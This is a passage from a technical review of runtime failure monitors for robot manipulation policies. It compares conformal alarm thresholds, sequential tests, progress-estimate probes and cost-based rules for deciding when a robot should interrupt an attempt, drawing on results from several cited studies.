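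In simulation, the band still worked when the researchers raised a camera by 10 cm in the middle of an attempt. In tests on a real robot, they crumpled the towel to be folded and put a spatula next to it, or had the robot wipe up a spill with a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. With the original band, most scores then marked most attempts as failures, and the share of successes without an alarm was at times close to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky enough to deserve an alarm. They may have been, but the robot still completed the task. The researchers also calibrated separate bands for the new conditions, which requires successful attempts in those conditions.

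New tasks cause similar problems. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one detector for many tasks on a VLA's internal activations, using both successful and failed attempts. They calibrated the band on successful attempts at familiar tasks and applied it to new tasks. The false-alarm rate came close to the target in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three, including the real robot. No other detector they tested kept to the target in all five.

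*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses the same kind of band and treats the first crossing as the moment when the failure began. Its detector learns from labels for individual time steps, because labelling every step of a failed attempt as a failure mislabels the steps before the mistake. This should improve the timing, but the conformal guarantee only limits how often successful attempts cross the band. In a failed attempt, the crossing may come long before or after the mistake.

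### A threshold for each step

Setting each step's threshold at the 95% quantile of that step's scores would bring back the original problem, because every step would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in its results. Its monitor, FIPER, has one score for unfamiliar images and another for how scattered the policy's possible actions are. It adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Requiring both cannot produce more false alarms than using either score alone, so a false-alarm guarantee for either score also holds for the combination. Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real task, and averaged the results over false-alarm targets from 1 to 10%.

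| Threshold | Guarantee for the whole attempt | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from the highest scores | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Band | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Separate quantile at each step | No | 91% | 35% |

Römer and colleagues used the separate quantiles for their main results because they gave the best combination of accuracy and early detection. The guarantee therefore does not apply to those results.

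The constant threshold and the band also exceeded the average target of 5.5%. One likely reason is that the tests included altered objects and starting positions. Another is that Römer and colleagues reused the calibration attempts to train the network that recognises unfamiliar images, although they note that the proof requires separate data. Ten successes are also very few. By the ranking argument, they support a finite constant threshold only for targets of at least 1/11 (9.1%), and a band must use some of the ten to estimate its shape.

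Their comparison also shows that differences in attempt length can make a monitor look better than it is. Scores that accumulated over the whole attempt identified failures mainly because failed attempts last longer. Gu and colleagues point out that simulated LIBERO attempts stop at success, while failed ones always run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted elapsed time would appear perfect. To avoid this, they compared detectors at the length of the shortest attempt at each task. The highest shortfall $M$ has a milder form of the same bias, because a longer attempt includes more checks.

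### Sequential tests

A conformal threshold is valid at every moment of an attempt, but only for attempts like those in the calibration set, including in length. Sequential tests can run for any length of time and work like a series of bets against the claim that the attempt is going well. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each check by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, no matter how many checks the monitor makes.

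Suppose that in a sound attempt, each check has at most a 10% chance of showing slow progress, whatever happened before. The monitor multiplies its capital by 5.5 after a slow check and by 0.5 after a normal one. The expected factor is at most $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$. Two slow checks at the start raise the capital to 30 and trigger an alarm. After ten normal checks, the capital is only 0.001, and triggering an alarm takes six slow checks in a row. More elaborate bets can reduce this delay.

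The condition "whatever happened before" is hard to meet. If the network misjudges an unusual cup throughout an attempt, one slow reading makes another more likely, and the 10% limit no longer holds. A conformal threshold accounts for this correlation automatically, but a sequential test is valid only if the probability for each check is correct given all the earlier ones.

### Limits on missed failures

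With recordings of failures, researchers can also bound the rate of missed failures. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) notes that Luo and colleagues did this for a fault detector, using recordings of unsafe trajectories. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bounds both kinds of error at once and counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes no later than the failure.

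Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters that reads the internal activations of a VLA. At each step it outputs a failure score and the likely type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a wrong object. This takes 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini, a vision-language model, to label the moment in the videos when each failure became apparent. They trained the network on each failed attempt only up to that moment, because they wanted it to recognise what precedes a failure.

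The researchers compared detectors by the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On simulated tasks that required a skill absent from the training data, VLA-TuG scored 39.0% and the recurrent version of SAFE scored 30.1%. On the real robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8% and SAFE 25.1%, but SAFE scored higher when the researchers shifted the labelled failure times by one second. SAFE also scored higher on one of the simulated benchmarks.

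Podolinsky and colleagues set the alarm threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a minimum rate of early detection $\beta$. For each of 181 possible thresholds, the method counts the false alarms and early detections in the calibration attempts. It accepts a threshold only if counts this good would be very unlikely if either true rate missed its target. With at least 90% probability over calibration sets, every accepted threshold meets both targets. The method then picks the accepted threshold with the most early detections. If it accepts none, it returns no threshold.

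Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so each test has to be strict. The search has 40 starting points, and each is allowed a fortieth of the permitted 10% error, or 0.25%. With 80 calibration successes and a false-alarm target of 20%, a threshold passes only if at most 6 successes have an alarm, while the ranking method would accept up to 15.

Podolinsky and colleagues ran this 14 times on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-X, dividing the tasks into familiar and new ones in different ways. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run where the method accepted a threshold. The table shows how often the targets held on new tasks. The columns for VLA-TuG count only the runs with an accepted threshold, while those for the two conformal methods count all 14.

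| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs with an accepted threshold | False-alarm target held, VLA-TuG | Early-detection target held, VLA-TuG | False-alarm target held, highest-score ranking | False-alarm target held, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none accepted | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% | 21% |
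| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Podolinsky and colleagues summarise these results as bounds on both errors that remained valid in up to 86% of runs on new tasks, against at most 21% for the baselines. But the 86% is six of seven runs and applies only to the false-alarm target. The 21% is for the ranking method at targets of 15% and above, and the band reached 29%. Several runs shared the same new tasks, and Podolinsky and colleagues describe the percentages as trends.

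Much of VLA-TuG's advantage seems to come from its stricter thresholds. At a false-alarm target of 20%, its false-alarm rate averaged 10% on familiar tasks, so it was still below the target when it rose to 16% on new ones. The ranking method's rate rose from 19% to 37%. With a target of 10%, the ranking method performed almost the same on new tasks as VLA-TuG with a target of 20%. Both had false-alarm rates of about 16%, and they caught 35% and 37% of failures in time. These averages cover different sets of runs, but they suggest that a simple conformal threshold with a safety margin would work about as well on new tasks.

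On familiar tasks, the ranking method kept its false-alarm rate within a 15% target in only 57% of runs, although the rate averaged 14.2%. This is consistent with its guarantee, which applies to the average over calibration sets. Learn-then-Test offers a stronger guarantee for the particular calibration set used, and it abstains when the data cannot support the user's targets.

The guaranteed rates are modest, however. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 15% of attempts would have equal rates of false alarms and detections, so targets of 15% for both hardly distinguish a useful monitor from a useless one. The two targets also give a lower limit on the probability that an alarm is right. If a share $\pi$ of attempts fail, this limit is

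$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

About 58% of the LIBERO-X attempts failed. With the targets for false alarms and early detection both at 15%, the limit is also 58%, no better than assuming that an attempt with an alarm is as likely to fail as any other. With targets of 20% and 35%, the limit rises to 71%. For a policy that fails in only 10% of attempts, those same targets would give a limit of 16%.

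The method also needs many failures with known times. The LIBERO-X calibration sets each contained 92 to 120 such failures. On the real robot, each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes, too few to guarantee both rates, so all the evidence for the joint guarantee comes from simulation.

### Bounds computed before deployment

A different kind of guarantee limits how often a policy fails overall. Vincent and colleagues compute it from $n$ independent test runs with $k$ failures. Their upper bound is the highest failure rate $q$ at which so few failures would still have a reasonable chance of occurring:

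$$\bar{q} = \max\{\,q : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, q) \le k) \ge \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n, q)$ is the number of failures in $n$ runs with failure rate $q$, and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, 50 runs without a failure give a bound of 5.8%, and 50 runs with two failures give 12.1%. The bound works for any policy and any robot because it uses only the number of runs and failures. Learn-then-Test uses the same binomial calculation to test its thresholds.

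The runs can be in simulation or on a real robot, but they must match the conditions of deployment. Vincent and colleagues also show how to widen the bound to allow for a difference between simulation and reality, but the user has to specify how large that difference could be. If a developer computes bounds for several policies and picks the policy with the lowest one, the calculation needs a correction because that bound may be low by chance.

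Such a bound applies to the policy as a whole. A failure rate below 5.8% may be low enough to put a robot to work, but it can't show whether the current attempt is going wrong and should be stopped. Testing the policy together with its monitor and counting only failures without an alarm combines the two approaches. If 200 test attempts include three such failures, the same formula gives 95% confidence that at most 3.8% of attempts will fail without an alarm. This requires no assumption about the monitor's probabilities, but the test attempts have to run without interruption.

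## Evidence on distributions and point estimates

A conformal threshold limits false alarms for any score, including one computed from a single progress number. Predicting a distribution is therefore useful only if it helps the monitor detect more failures, or detect them earlier, at the same false-alarm rate. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, although several provide indirect evidence.

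Most developers don't use a distribution at runtime. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) lists a single score per state as the most common output of progress models. *Robometer* uses ten bins so that its network can represent several plausible levels of progress, and *Beyond Monotonic Progress* uses bins to make its estimates more stable, but both keep only the mean.

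Most of the measured benefits concern training. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), robots that learned from a distributional value function succeeded in 91% of long tasks, compared with 78% for a method that learns a single value. Those experiments compared policies and did not use the value function to raise alarms.

### When the predicted width can help

The upper-bound rule raises an alarm when $m + 2s < e$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in progress and $e$ is the expected pace. If $s$ is the same at every check, the rule only compares the point estimate $m$ with a fixed threshold, $e - 2s$. A point-estimate rule set to the same false-alarm rate then produces identical alarms. The distribution can help only if $s$ varies and is larger where the estimates are less accurate.

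In a made-up example, a monitor checks the robot once while it closes its gripper and once while it carries the object. When nothing is wrong, the error in the estimated gain has a standard deviation of 4 points during the grasp and 1 point during carrying. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and each rule's threshold gives a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts. The table shows each rule's chance of detecting a slowdown that reduces the robot's gain by 5 points.

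| Rule | Slowdown while carrying | Slowdown during the grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate with one threshold | 6% | 35% |
| Distribution with correct widths | 99.9% | 24% |
| Distribution with the two widths swapped | 0% | 35% |

The single threshold has to be 6.6 points to allow for noise during the grasp, but that is much too high for carrying. When the predicted distributions have the correct widths, the monitor allows a shortfall of 7.8 points during the grasp but only 2.0 while carrying. If the network instead predicts a narrow distribution during the grasp and a wide one while carrying, the monitor allows a shortfall of 26 points while carrying, which is worse than using the single threshold.

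But a point estimate can also have different thresholds for different stages. A researcher could measure the errors on held-out successes and set the same margins of 7.8 and 2.0 points, much as a conformal band does. If the margin depended on estimated progress instead of elapsed time, it would also stay correct when the robot runs late. The predicted width would then help only when progress is harder to estimate in some attempts than in others at the same stage, for example because glare hides one cup and not another.

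### Results of Bellman-Guided Retrials

Du and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks and two tasks with a real arm. In the first simulation, the robot had to lift a shower caddy while an invisible barrier blocked two of the places where the robot could grip it. In the second, the robot lifted objects from its training data, ten new objects, and a set of objects chosen because the policy did worst on them. The real arm lifted toy kitchen objects, some wrapped in slippery plastic film, and opened the door of a tool cabinet.

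The lifting experiments compared the policy alone with three versions that could retry. The first retried at fixed intervals, set to the average length of a demonstration plus a small buffer. The second retried when the monitor raised an alarm. The third, the full method, also steered new attempts away from earlier mistakes. Each simulated result comes from 100 trials on each of three training seeds, and each real result comes from 20 trials. Every version faced the same objects and starting positions, as closely as the real setup allowed.

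The full method had a higher success rate than the policy alone, by about 20 percentage points in simulation and about 50 on the real arm. The real-arm estimate has a wide margin of error because it comes from only twenty trials. If successes rose from 6 to 16, for example, the 95% interval for the gain would run from roughly 23 to 77 points, though even the lower end would be a substantial improvement.

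The table gives the mean number of steps to success in simulated object lifting, with each failure counted as 400 steps.

| Objects | Policy alone | Retries at fixed intervals | Monitor alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From training | 171 | 184 | 160 | 136 |
| New | 198 | 202 | 172 | 172 |
| Chosen as difficult | 246 | 232 | 192 | 177 |
| Average | 205 | 206 | 174 | 162 |

Retrying on a schedule brought no gain on average. It slowed the robot on easy objects and helped a little on difficult ones. Using the monitor to time the same recovery movement cut the average from 206 steps to 174. Steering away from past mistakes saved another 12 steps, though this difference is less clear given the stated uncertainties of 11 and 7 steps.

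These results are good evidence that a progress network can choose useful moments to retry, but they don't show that it needs to output a distribution. The schedule ignores the camera images, so any monitor that can recognise an empty gripper has a good chance of beating it. Du and colleagues did not test a network with a single output, or their own network with the two means compared directly.

One figure suggests that a point estimate might have worked well. It plots the difference between the current value and an earlier one, minus the expected change, as a real arm tries to pick up a plastic lime. The curve drops below zero three times, each time a few frames after the lime slips out of the gripper. The figure's description mentions no margin for uncertainty. However, this is a single example, and a rule without a margin might raise many false alarms during successful attempts.

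Du and colleagues chose among saved versions of the value function based on runs of the whole system. This may also have favoured the monitor over the policy alone and the scheduled retries, which had no value function to select. They describe the search as very light, but do not say whether it used separate trials from those they report.

The researchers lost access to the test environment before they could finish the door task experiments. On this task, the full method more than doubled the success rate of the policy alone, which was the only baseline they had tested. Scheduled retries might also have freed an arm stuck against the handle.

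### Following one peak

The best evidence for keeping the whole distribution comes from REMORA, Wang and colleagues' progress model, which has a memory of earlier images. Following one peak of the distribution instead of taking the median cut the model's error from 6.0 to 3.3 points on the medicine bottles, but made almost no difference on the parcels, where mistakes were rare.

The data come from ReSTEP, a collection of 3,156 recordings totaling nearly 16 hours of robot work. In the bottle task, the robot picks up a bottle, turns it until a camera can see its code, puts it in a basket and returns to its starting position. Annotations mark these stages and 400 intervals with errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped bottle.

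Unlike $t/T$, the progress labels fall during a mistake. Each stage has a fixed share of the total progress, and the label normally rises at a constant rate within it. Suppose the robot drops a bottle when the label is at 40% and rising by 0.2 points per frame. If the mistake lasts 50 frames, the label falls at the same rate to 30%. If the stage ends at 60% and has 100 frames left, the label then rises by 0.3 points per frame. The network can therefore learn what a setback looks like, although the size of the setback in the labels is a convention.

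Both readouts used the same predicted probabilities from the same trained network, so any difference in their results comes from the readout. The distributions contained information about the robot's stage that the median discarded. A network with a single output would have had no peaks to choose between. Peak selection also ordered the moments of an attempt more accurately than the median did. Its rank correlation with the labels was 0.959, compared with 0.870 for the median.

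The median had a large error, but a model that gives a single score can still be accurate. Wang and colleagues also used the same labels to train SARM, an existing model that uses stage annotations and gives one progress score. Its error on the bottle task was 3.5 points, almost as low as REMORA's, and its rank correlation was higher, at 0.978. But SARM's estimates were much less steady. The change from one frame to the next differed from the preceding change by 1.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 for REMORA. This matters when a monitor subtracts one estimate from another.

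On the parcel task, the choice of memory affected the average error more than the choice of readout. The error was 1.5 points with four sets of images from the last tenth of a second. Spreading the four sets over three seconds reduced it to 1.14, and the recurrent memory reduced it to 1.10. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the bottle task, where memory might matter more.

Wang and colleagues measured how well the selected peak matched the labels. They did not use the width around the peak or set an alarm threshold, so these results do not test an upper bound. They also could not have measured missed failures, because every recording in ReSTEP ends with the task complete.

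### A linear point estimate

The linear progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues is a much simpler monitor. For the simulated tests, they trained it on the activations of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ in 300 successful demonstrations of six tasks, holding out a fifth of the demonstrations to validate it and set the threshold. They then tested it on 600 attempts, half of which failed.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the share of failures caught at every possible false-alarm rate. The area under it equals the probability that a random failed attempt has a higher score than a random successful one, with ties counted as half:

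$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{fail}} > S_{\text{success}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{fail}} = S_{\text{success}})$$

For a whole attempt, $S$ is the highest score reached. If three failures score 9, 6 and 4 and three successes score 5, 3 and 2, the failure scores higher in eight of the nine failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Raising an alarm for scores above 5 catches two of the three failures without a false alarm, but catching the third would also cause one false alarm. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many impractical ones, so it is best read alongside the share of failures caught at a low false-alarm rate.

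The probe's AUROC in simulation was 0.909. The table compares it with SAFE and with the progress estimate of *Robometer*.

| Monitor | Trained on failures | AUROC for whole attempts | Failures caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 64% |
| SAFE, simple network | Yes | 0.930 | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent network | Yes | 0.923 | 72% |
| Robometer, as released | Yes | 0.779 | 33% |
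| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | 72% |

The probe did slightly worse than the best alternatives, but it needed no failed attempts and has only about 2,000 parameters. It produces an estimate in 0.026 milliseconds, while Robometer, with 4 billion parameters, takes 550. Unlike the probe, Robometer learned to predict a distribution, but their AUROCs were similar after fine-tuning. This comparison is weak evidence on whether predicting a distribution helps, because the two models differ in almost every other respect and the monitor used only Robometer's mean.

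More accurate progress estimates also did not always come with better failure detection. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations of other networks and measured how much of the variation in progress the probes explained on successful attempts. A probe on the fine-tuned Robometer explained 76% and detected failures with an AUROC of 0.81. A probe on PaliGemma, the general vision-language model underlying $\pi_{0.5}$, explained 69% but had an AUROC of 0.88. REMORA's more accurate estimates might therefore not produce better alarms.

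### Scores that reward waiting

The longer duration of failed attempts can inflate the probe's AUROC, because its score depends directly on elapsed time:

$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the estimated fraction of the task remaining and $\mu_T$ is the mean length of the successful demonstrations. If the estimate never changed, the score would still rise at every step. An attempt that ran to the time limit would score higher than one that ended early because it succeeded, regardless of the images.

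This effect can be very large. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied simulated attempts in which all 262 failures ran to the 220-step limit. A score that only counted the action chunks so far had an AUROC of 1.000. Another monitor measured the time since the robot's hand last moved by more than a centimetre. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole attempts but only 0.637 over an early part of each task.

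In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used 816 new attempts by a fixed policy to test a clock that raises an alarm after a set number of steps and uses no sensors. Its balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 96.5% when they changed only the rule for ending an attempt. A monitor can legitimately use elapsed time, but a high score doesn't show that its progress estimate contributed anything.

Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare the probe with a clock, so it is unknown how much elapsed time contributed to its 0.909. They also computed AUROC for individual moments, to test whether the probe scored moments after a failure higher than normal ones, and got 0.788 in simulation. Elapsed time can raise this figure too, because moments after a failure tend to come late in an attempt.

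### The probe on a real robot

The hardware results vary much more between tasks. The table gives the AUROC for individual moments, with 20 attempts per task. The version of FAIL-Detect used here measures how unusual the VLA's activations are and, like the probe, needs no failed attempts.

| Task | Progress probe | FAIL-Detect | Robometer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
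| Putting a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Picking up one of two spoons | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Moving an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Moving an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Pouring coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average stated by Bhardwaj and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Average of the six scores | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The stated averages do not match the scores above them, and the difference changes which monitor ranks first. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the figure as an average across tasks, but averaging the scores that way puts FAIL-Detect ahead of the probe. They may instead have pooled the moments from all the tasks before computing AUROC.

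For monitors tested on tasks left out of their training, the stated averages do match the individual scores: 0.81 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. The probe's improvement over 0.72 comes almost entirely from an unexplained jump on the coffee bean task. Its strong results on stacking blocks and moving candy suggest that a point estimate can work well on a real robot, but these data do not establish that it is the best choice overall.

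### The trend in a point estimate

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a point estimate to decide when a robot should abandon what it is doing during reinforcement learning. A person normally watches such training and takes over when the robot gets stuck. UniIntervene instead hands control to a learned recovery policy, and the person steps in only if that fails.

A low value alone does not trigger a recovery, because values can dip briefly during contact or regrasping. The system adds up the shortfall over the last eight steps:

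$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

Here $V_t$ is the estimated value, close to 0 at the start of a task and 1 at success, and $\Delta V$ is its change in one step. The expected pace is 0.005 per step. Older shortfalls count for less, and a fast step can make up for a slow one.

A network predicts $R_t$, and a sigmoid function converts the prediction into a score. Recovery starts when the score reaches 0.5, which happens when the sigmoid's input is zero. By the published formula, recovery therefore starts as soon as the weighted average gain falls to half a point per step. The factor $1 - V_t$ is meant to reduce interventions near the end of a task, but it changes only the size of $R_t$, not its sign, so removing it would not change the alarms if $R_t$ were calculated exactly.

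The rule has no explicit margin for uncertainty, but its low expected pace provides a fixed tolerance, which serves the same purpose as the standard deviation in Bellman-Guided Retrials. A successful episode of 42 steps gains about 2.4 points per step on average, and one of 95 steps gains about 1.1. The robot can therefore slow to about a fifth of its average speed in the shorter episode, or about half in the longer one, before recovery starts.

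Across five real tasks, the system reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. When Deng and colleagues removed the trend from the trigger on two of the tasks, human control rose from 11.1% to 16.9% of steps, and success fell from 95% to 85%, or from 38 to 34 successes in 40 test episodes (20 per task).

They also report a drop in F1 from 0.882 to 0.832. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of target moments that the monitor finds. But the target moments came from rules that detect plateaus, declines and sudden drops in the value curve, which gives a trigger that uses the trend an obvious advantage. The drop in human control is therefore better evidence.

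These results support monitoring recent changes in the value, as Bellman-Guided Retrials also does, instead of the current value. They don't show whether a predicted width would improve the trigger. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated value can start a recovery too early or too late.

### The missing comparison

The strongest argument for predicting a distribution is that one image can fit two stages of a task. A distribution can show a peak for each stage, while a single number hides the ambiguity. REMORA nearly halved its error on the bottle task by choosing between the peaks. A monitor could also use the width of the predicted distribution to adjust its margin during an attempt when a particular object is hard to see, which is not possible with a threshold based on past attempts.

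For now, a point estimate with a calibrated threshold is the better default, since no one has shown that the width of a predicted distribution improves alarms. The strongest argument for the point estimate is that its margin can come from errors measured on the robot's own successful attempts, so the monitor doesn't depend on unchecked predicted probabilities, which are least trustworthy on the unfamiliar images that failures produce. The probe also shows that such a monitor can be very small and still detect many failures.

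Settling the question would take one network with two readouts:

1. Train a progress network with bins on successful demonstrations, and record its predictions during several hundred uninterrupted attempts by the policy.
2. At every check, compute the shortfall $e - m$ from the means alone, and the shortfall in standard deviations, $(e - m)/s$.
3. Use the same held-out successes to set a threshold for each score, so that both give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts.
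4. Compare the share of failures that each score catches by several fixed times.

At each of these times, the comparison should include only attempts at the same task that are still running, as Li and colleagues recommend. A monitor that uses only elapsed time then gives the same output for every attempt, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%. The comparison should also include a version of the point estimate with a separate margin for each stage. Otherwise, the distribution might perform better only because it accounts for grasping being noisier than carrying.

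A further test would swap the predicted widths between attempts with the same estimated progress. If the alarms were just as good afterwards, the widths would contain no useful information beyond the stage of the task, and one fixed margin per stage could replace them.

The experiment would not need an unusual amount of data. Both scores come from the same attempts, so only failures that one score detects and the other misses affect the difference between their detection rates. If there were 300 failures, as in the simulated tests of Bhardwaj and colleagues, and the scores disagreed on a tenth of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points. With two separate sets of 300 failures, the margin would be nearly 8 points if each score detected about 64%. Uncertainty in the thresholds would increase both margins.

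*RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for value models in simulation and on real robots, could supply some of the recordings. It tests whether a model's largest drop in value begins when the error does, and whether the value responds correctly to attempts at recovery. Its measures use a single value at each moment, so researchers would need to save the predicted probabilities as well. They would also need to add successful attempts by the same policy to set the thresholds.

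## When an alarm is worth acting on

A monitor can detect failures accurately and still make a robot less productive. Interrupting a failing attempt helps only if the robot then does better than if it had carried on, and interrupting a sound attempt wastes its progress. The right alarm threshold therefore depends on the intervention as well as the probability of failure.

### The cost rule

Let $w$ be the probability that the attempt will fail if the robot carries on. Let $G$ be the average saving from intervening in a failing attempt, and $H$ the average loss from intervening in a sound one. Continuing has a higher expected cost than intervening when $wG > (1-w)H$, which gives the rule

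$$\text{intervene if}\quad w > \frac{H}{G + H}$$

This is the standard threshold for decisions in which different errors carry different penalties, the subject of *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

Suppose an attempt normally takes 10 seconds and the alarm comes after 5. A sound attempt needs 5 more seconds. A failing one runs for another 20 seconds until the time limit, a person then spends 60 seconds resetting the scene, and a new attempt takes 10 seconds, for a total of 90. Resetting at the alarm and trying again takes 70 seconds in either case, so it saves 20 seconds if the attempt is failing and loses 65 if it is sound.

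The robot could instead back off, try again and finish 10 seconds after the alarm. If this works in half of the failing attempts and the other half still take 90 seconds, the average is 50 seconds, a saving of 40. Backing off from a sound attempt loses only 5 seconds, unless it makes the robot drop an object it had securely grasped. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of attempts fail and that the monitor detects all of them.

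| Intervention | Saved if failing | Lost if sound | Intervene if the probability of failure exceeds | Highest affordable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 40 s | 5 s | 11% | 89% |
| Retraction that ruins one sound attempt in five | 40 s | 21 s | 34% | 21% |
| Full reset | 20 s | 65 s | 76% | 3.4% |

The upper bound of Du and colleagues uses the same margin for every intervention. Its confidence level cannot be compared directly with the thresholds in the table, because it concerns the expected pace, and a robot can fall behind for a second and still succeed. To compare them, a developer would have to measure how often attempts with a given shortfall go on to fail.

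### Restarting from saved states

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues developed an evaluation method, RESCUE, that compares interrupting a simulated attempt with letting it continue from the same state. They recorded 1,562 attempts by two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, mostly on altered versions of LIBERO tasks. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy so that they could restore it many times and try different actions from it.

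In some of these restarts, or branches, the policy continued as before. In others, the arm first ran a fixed recovery script of 20 or 30 steps. It froze, lowered and released whatever it held if the last gripper command called for this, pulled back, and returned control to the policy. Small random disturbances to the arm made the branches differ. Each branch had only the time left in the original attempt. The researchers ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 saved states.

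Most states had only four branches, though those near the borderline had 16. To avoid calling a state recoverable after a few lucky runs, the researchers used a cautious estimate of the success rate, the 25% quantile of a Beta distribution based on the results. With four branches, at least three must succeed for this estimate to exceed 50%.

The recoverability horizon is the latest saved state from which at least one available intervention reaches the required success rate, here 50%:

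$$H = \max\{\,t : \max_{a} \hat{Q}(s_t, a) \ge 0.5\,\}$$

Here $\hat{Q}(s_t, a)$ is the estimated chance of success after intervention $a$ from the state at step $t$. If no state qualifies, the attempt has no horizon. The table shows how many failed attempts had at least one qualifying state.

| Policy and conditions | Failed attempts | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
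| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise added to its actions | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, stronger noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

On the altered tasks, either continuing the policy or running the script could recover 34 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures, compared with 14 for continuing alone. But when the policy failed because of added noise, the script did worse than continuing. A noisy policy may well succeed on another try from the same position, so the script mostly uses up time.

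The horizon also came early. For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, its median was step 44 of 220 under continuation and step 64 when the script was also available. When the robot later dropped an object, the continuation horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so an alarm triggered by a visible drop would often come too late. Every monitor tested raised most of its alarms after the continuation horizon. But alarms at random times were also late for about 73% of recoverable failures in the OpenVLA-OFT tests, so lateness alone does not show that a monitor has poor timing.

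In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit on a physical robot carrying objects on a flat plate at full speed. They replayed the same motion with an emergency stop at different moments, narrowing the search interval each time, until they identified the last moment at which stopping kept the object on the plate.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

A reset starts a fresh attempt whatever state the robot was in, so its value can be calculated from ordinary logs without branches. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the penalty for a reset at 1 and chose the penalty per step, $c$, so that a successful attempt of median length has a total step penalty of 0.1. For OpenVLA-OFT the median is 97 steps, so $c = 0.1/97 \approx 0.00103$. They compared resetting at every alarm with never intervening.

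Detecting a failure saves only robot time. The robot stops at step $t_d$ instead of running until the time limit $T_f$, but it needs a reset either way. The saving is $c(T_f - t_d)$.

A false alarm at step $t_{fa}$ ends an attempt that would have succeeded at step $T_s$. Stopping early saves a cost of $c$ for each remaining step, but it adds 1 for the reset and $C$, the average cost of completing the task from a fresh start. The net loss is $1 + C - c(T_s - t_{fa})$.

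Suppose a share $p$ of attempts fail and the monitor detects a share $d$ of those failures. The average saving per attempt is then $p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)$. With a false-alarm rate $f$, the average loss is $(1-p)f$ times the loss from one false alarm. Setting the two equal gives the break-even rate:

$$f^{*} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})}$$

The worked example is OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, with the monitor that measures the time since the robot's hand last moved:

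1. The policy fails in 13.7% of attempts, so there are 0.159 failures for every success.
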